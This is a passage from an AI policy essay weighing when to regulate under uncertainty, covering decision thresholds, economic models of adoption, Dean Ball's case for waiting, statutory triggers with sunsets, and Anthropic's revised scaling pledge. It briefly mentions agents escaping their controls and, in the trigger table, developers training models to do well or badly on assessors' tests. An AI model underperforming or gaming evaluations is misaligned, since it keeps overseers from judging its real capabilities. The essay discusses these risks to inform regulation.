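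Commenting on the essay at AI Snake Oil, the newsletter's earlier name, Aryeh Englander replied that if nobody can estimate existential risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't know that restricting AI development would probably increase it. Englander accepts that policies should be helpful on balance if the risk is negligible, but asks whether they shouldn't also be if it is high. A product manager at Metaculus argues in *a case for nuanced risk assessment* that stating beliefs as probabilities at least lets others check later who was right about AI progress.

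Another reply is that a legislature seldom needs an exact figure. In a comment on the newsletter of Gary Marcus, a critic of large language models, a doctoral researcher argues that the probability of disaster matters only in relation to a specific decision, so an analyst should first find the threshold at which the decision would change. If informed estimates of *p* run from 15% to 70%, the disagreement doesn't affect the vote when the threshold is 8%, but it does when the threshold is 33%.

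This reply answers much of the objection, though not all of it, because the threshold depends on guesses about losses. But a test that allows only policies that do no harm if their assumptions are wrong would exclude the rule in the example however likely the path claim became, because the rule causes a loss of 10 if the claim is false. A legislature that applied the test strictly would be acting as if *p* were always below the break-even point. Narayanan and Kapoor's moral argument is stronger when reasonable estimates of *p* fall on both sides of that point, and in that case it supports rules that a government can easily reverse.

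### Learning while the technology spreads

In the example, the legislature learns nothing until a warning arrives. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a society that learns gradually while it decides how widely to use a new technology. Every sector starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, the disaster arrives at a random time, and some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back. The damage is proportional to how good the technology has become, since a more capable system does more harm in the wrong hands.

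Society learns by watching. Let μ₀ be the initial belief that a disaster is coming, and λ the yearly rate at which it would arrive if it is. After *t* years without a disaster, the belief has fallen to

μ(*t*) = μ₀*e*^(−λ*t*) / (μ₀*e*^(−λ*t*) + 1 − μ₀).

A sector should switch when the extra output it would gain this year exceeds

μ(*t*) × λ × η × (the lifetime loss from being unable to switch back),

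where η is the chance of getting stuck. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with μ₀ at 20%, λ at 5% a year and η at 50%, so at the start each sector that has switched has a 0.5% chance per year of being caught in a disaster it can't leave. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2% a year, and they compare new ones that improve by 2.6% and 3.8%. Their formula gives these results:

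| Years without a disaster | Belief that one is coming | Best share of sectors using the 2.6% technology | Best share using the 3.8% technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

The best policy is to adopt slowly at first and speed up once a disaster looks unlikely. After the early years, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly. Damage grows faster in a sector stuck with such a technology, and when the eventual benefits are enormous, a delay of a few years sacrifices relatively little of them. Firms left to themselves adopt too quickly because other people bear part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore propose barring the technology from the most dangerous sectors until a set date and letting other sectors choose freely.

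The result depends on damages being large. In a sector where the damage would be smaller than the benefit, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner. The numbers are only examples, and Acemoglu and Lensman stress how uncertain the real values are. They also assume that the disaster is equally likely to become apparent whether many sectors use the technology or none do.

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) changes that last assumption. In its model, people discover harms only by using AI, and wider use reveals them sooner. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but has a 40% chance of also doing damage of 3 in each. Full adoption loses 0.2 on average in the first period (1 − 0.4 × 3), but it also reveals whether AI is harmful. If society can then stop using harmful AI, it has a 60% chance of gaining 1 in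 the second period, which is worth 0.54 if it discounts the future by a tenth. The total is +0.34, so full adoption is worthwhile despite the average loss in the first period. If society can't stop, it loses another 0.2 on average in the second period (0.18 after discounting), and the total is −0.38.

Both accounts of learning fit some of AI's harms. Schools probably can't find out how chatbots affect pupils without letting some pupils use them, and a school can stop using them later. Developers can learn a good deal about whether agents escape their controls by testing them in isolation before anyone adopts them. Caution is most valuable where people can learn without wide use and can't undo a mistake, as when a developer is about to publish the parameters of a model that may help someone make a pathogen. Neither account covers a danger that arises inside a single laboratory, because both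 concern how widely society uses a technology.

### Dean Ball's case for waiting

Dean Ball, who helped write the proposal to regulate AI companies instead of models, usually prefers to wait. He explains why in *How I Approach AI Policy*, a 2025 essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. He takes the possibility of AGI seriously, and expects systems quite unlike the language models of 2025 to appear between 2029 and 2035, though he wouldn't be surprised to be wrong in either direction. He thinks the 2025 models lacked the ability to act purposefully over long periods and to learn from experience in a way that lasts. But he will recommend a costly policy only if he is much more confident in the forecast behind it than he would need to be for a personal decision.

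His main reason is that regulation is path dependent, meaning that early choices constrain later ones. A law commits everyone to what its drafters believed when they wrote it. Agencies and companies then organise themselves around the law, which makes it hard to change even after those beliefs prove wrong. California's SB 1047 would have set legal thresholds based on training compute, and Ball says they were out of date before Governor Newsom vetoed the bill.

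Suppose, in the illustrative example, a mistaken rule costs 40 because nobody manages to repeal it, while a justified one still costs 10. Acting now is then worth 190*p* − 40(1 − *p*), and the break-even probability rises from 8% to 25%.

Ball opposed SB 1047, although he suspected that models would soon create new biological and cyber risks. He thought the models of the time were poor at what psychologists call system 2 reasoning, which includes reflecting on a problem, noticing mistakes and backtracking, and he publicly promised to reconsider if that changed. When OpenAI released o1, he suspected at once that it had this ability, and after a few weeks of experiments he was sure. A year later he supported SB 53, the successor to SB 1047.

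Ball said in advance what evidence would change his mind, which is better than just asking for more evidence because other people could check whether he kept his word. Path dependence can't fully explain why he changed his mind, though, since SB 53 also puts a compute threshold into statute. He had become more confident that the risk was real. The response still took a year, from OpenAI's preview of o1 in September 2024 to California's enactment of SB 53 in September 2025. That is a long delay when AI improves this quickly, and Ball was a single commentator who had already decided what to look for.

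A reader commenting on the essay objects that doing nothing also commits a society to a path. Ball himself predicts that the politics of AI will become coarser and more populist. The reader suggests that by the time Ball is sure which policy is right, sensible policies may no longer be able to pass. Winter and Bullock share this worry, and expect governments to miss the best moment for a measured response if they start preparing only when the risks are unmistakable.

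Events since then support part of this objection. The Civitas Institute notes that Congress has held dozens, possibly hundreds, of hearings on AI since 2022 and has chosen not to require checks on its deployment. Because Congress hadn't acted, officials restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026 through export controls, an improvised power with few safeguards against misuse. But regulation is still politically possible. OpenAI now asks for binding rules that it once thought unnecessary for models of this kind, and the elections of November 2026 improved the prospects of several bills. Delay seems to have made the eventual rules less predictable, which is a drawback even if they turn out stricter.

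### Triggers

A legislature can pass a rule now that takes effect only if a stated condition is met, which would be a formal version of what Ball did. Bullock's plan needs something like this because, as another reader of his article notes, a government that has built the capacity to regulate must still decide when to use it.

To see what a trigger adds, suppose that in the example it would bring the rule into force early enough to avoid 180. It works in 90% of cases if the path claim is true, and goes off by mistake in 10% of cases if the claim is false. It is then worth

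0.9*p* × (180 − 10) − 0.1(1 − *p*) × 10 = 154*p* − 1.

A trigger is better than ordinary waiting if *p* is above about 1%, and better than acting now if *p* is below about 20%. Above that, the expected loss from the trigger failing is too high. A trigger therefore suits a legislature that takes the path claim seriously but isn't convinced by it.

The law has to specify five things. The table gives an illustrative trigger for AI research that speeds itself up.

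| Part | Illustrative provision | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Outside assessors measure every quarter how fast a developer's models improve | The developer trains its models to do well, or badly, on the tests |
| Threshold | Models improve twice as fast as in the two years before the law | A company that is only catching up with its rivals crosses it |
| Declaration | An expert agency confirms the result within 30 days, and the rule takes effect if it misses the deadline | Officials under political pressure reject a sound result |
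| Rule that follows | An assessor must examine each new model before the developer uses it for AI research | Too few assessors are available |
| Sunset | The rule lapses after 18 months unless the agency makes a new finding | The rule lapses while the danger remains |

The choice of measurement matters most. Participants in a discussion of AGI and global risk thought definitions based on benchmarks were poorly suited to judging strategic risk (Federation of American Scientists, 2026). They would watch for systems that can automate much of research and development, work alone for long periods or affect military outcomes. These abilities are closer to what legislators fear but harder to express as a number, which is one reason to let an agency confirm the result.

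The law must also say how to treat uncertainty. For example, METR estimated the speed-up at Anthropic at 1.9 times, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. A rule with a threshold of two would not have taken effect if the law used the central estimate, but it would have if the law required only that the interval include two.

Frequent testing creates false alarms. If a quarterly test has a 5% chance of a false positive, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in five years is 64%. Requiring two positive results in a row cuts that to about 4%, but it delays the response by three months. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubled every four months, it would grow by about 70% during that delay. A legislature could accept more false alarms when a positive result triggers a mild rule, such as extra reporting, and require confirmation before a suspension.

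Triggers can also loosen rules. If a developer's figures stayed flat for several years, a law could require fewer assessments of it. Winter and Bullock accept that most of the preparations they recommend would become redundant if progress clearly stalled.

#### Sunsets and reviews

A sunset ends a rule on a fixed date unless someone renews it. A review requires officials to reconsider the rule but leaves it in force. California's SB 53, for example, requires yearly reports on definitions. Because politicians will often do nothing, the choice between a sunset and a review will often determine whether the rule survives.

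A sunset therefore suits a rule that would be expensive to keep by mistake. It also directly addresses Ball's worry about path dependence. If a mistaken rule expired before its cost rose from 10 to 40, the break-even probability in the example would return to 8%. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would have a sunset. A review suits inexpensive duties such as incident reporting, where losing the rule by accident would be worse than keeping it too long. Companies may also delay complying with a rule they expect to expire, so a sunset works best for rules that take effect at once.

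### Anthropic's abandoned pledge

Companies have set triggers for themselves. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards weren't adequate for what its models could do. It dropped the promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

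There is a serious argument for the change. If one careful company stops and its rivals don't, the dangerous system still gets built, perhaps a few months later and by people who worry less about it. The careful company also loses the money and influence it could have used to make AI safer. But the new condition weakens the promise when it matters most, because companies are most tempted to cut corners in a close race, when nobody has a significant lead.

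The pledge failed because the company it bound could rewrite it. Anthropic chose the tests and thresholds, judged the results and decided whether the policy still made sense. It could withdraw the promise instead of breaking it, and the pressure to do so grew as competition increased. Companies still sometimes restrain themselves voluntarily, as Anthropic and OpenAI did when they paused training in 2026. But those pauses were short and followed public embarrassment, whereas a trigger is supposed to work before anything has gone wrong.

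A statutory trigger would fix the part of this problem that comes from domestic competition. It would bind every covered American developer, so a company that paused wouldn't lose customers to a domestic rival. Someone outside the company would judge the results, and the company couldn't change the threshold when it became inconvenient. Companies that want to be careful but would lose too much business by acting alone might welcome it.

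Putting the commitment into law wouldn't make it permanent, because legislatures can revise what they pass, as Colorado did with its law on AI discrimination and the European Union did with the date of its high-risk rules. A limit that takes effect at a threshold is especially vulnerable to repeal, because the companies it would affect have a strong reason to lobby against it as they approach the threshold. Publishing the measurements every quarter would help, because voters could see if a legislature was removing the limit just before a company reached the threshold.

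An American statute also would not bind developers in other countries. RAND, a research organisation, modelled the race towards AGI and concluded that the incentive to speed up will persist until competitors have ways to coordinate, based on a shared understanding of the risks. A country that expects its rivals to continue is in much the same position as Anthropic was, and could suspend its own trigger for the same reason. Congress could make the strictest consequence, such as a halt to training, depend on similar action abroad. That condition would have the same weakness as Anthropic's new policy, so the milder consequences, such as closer inspection and tighter security, should take effect whatever other countries do. These reduce a developer's lead much less than a halt would, and tighter security may help preserve that lead by protecting against theft.
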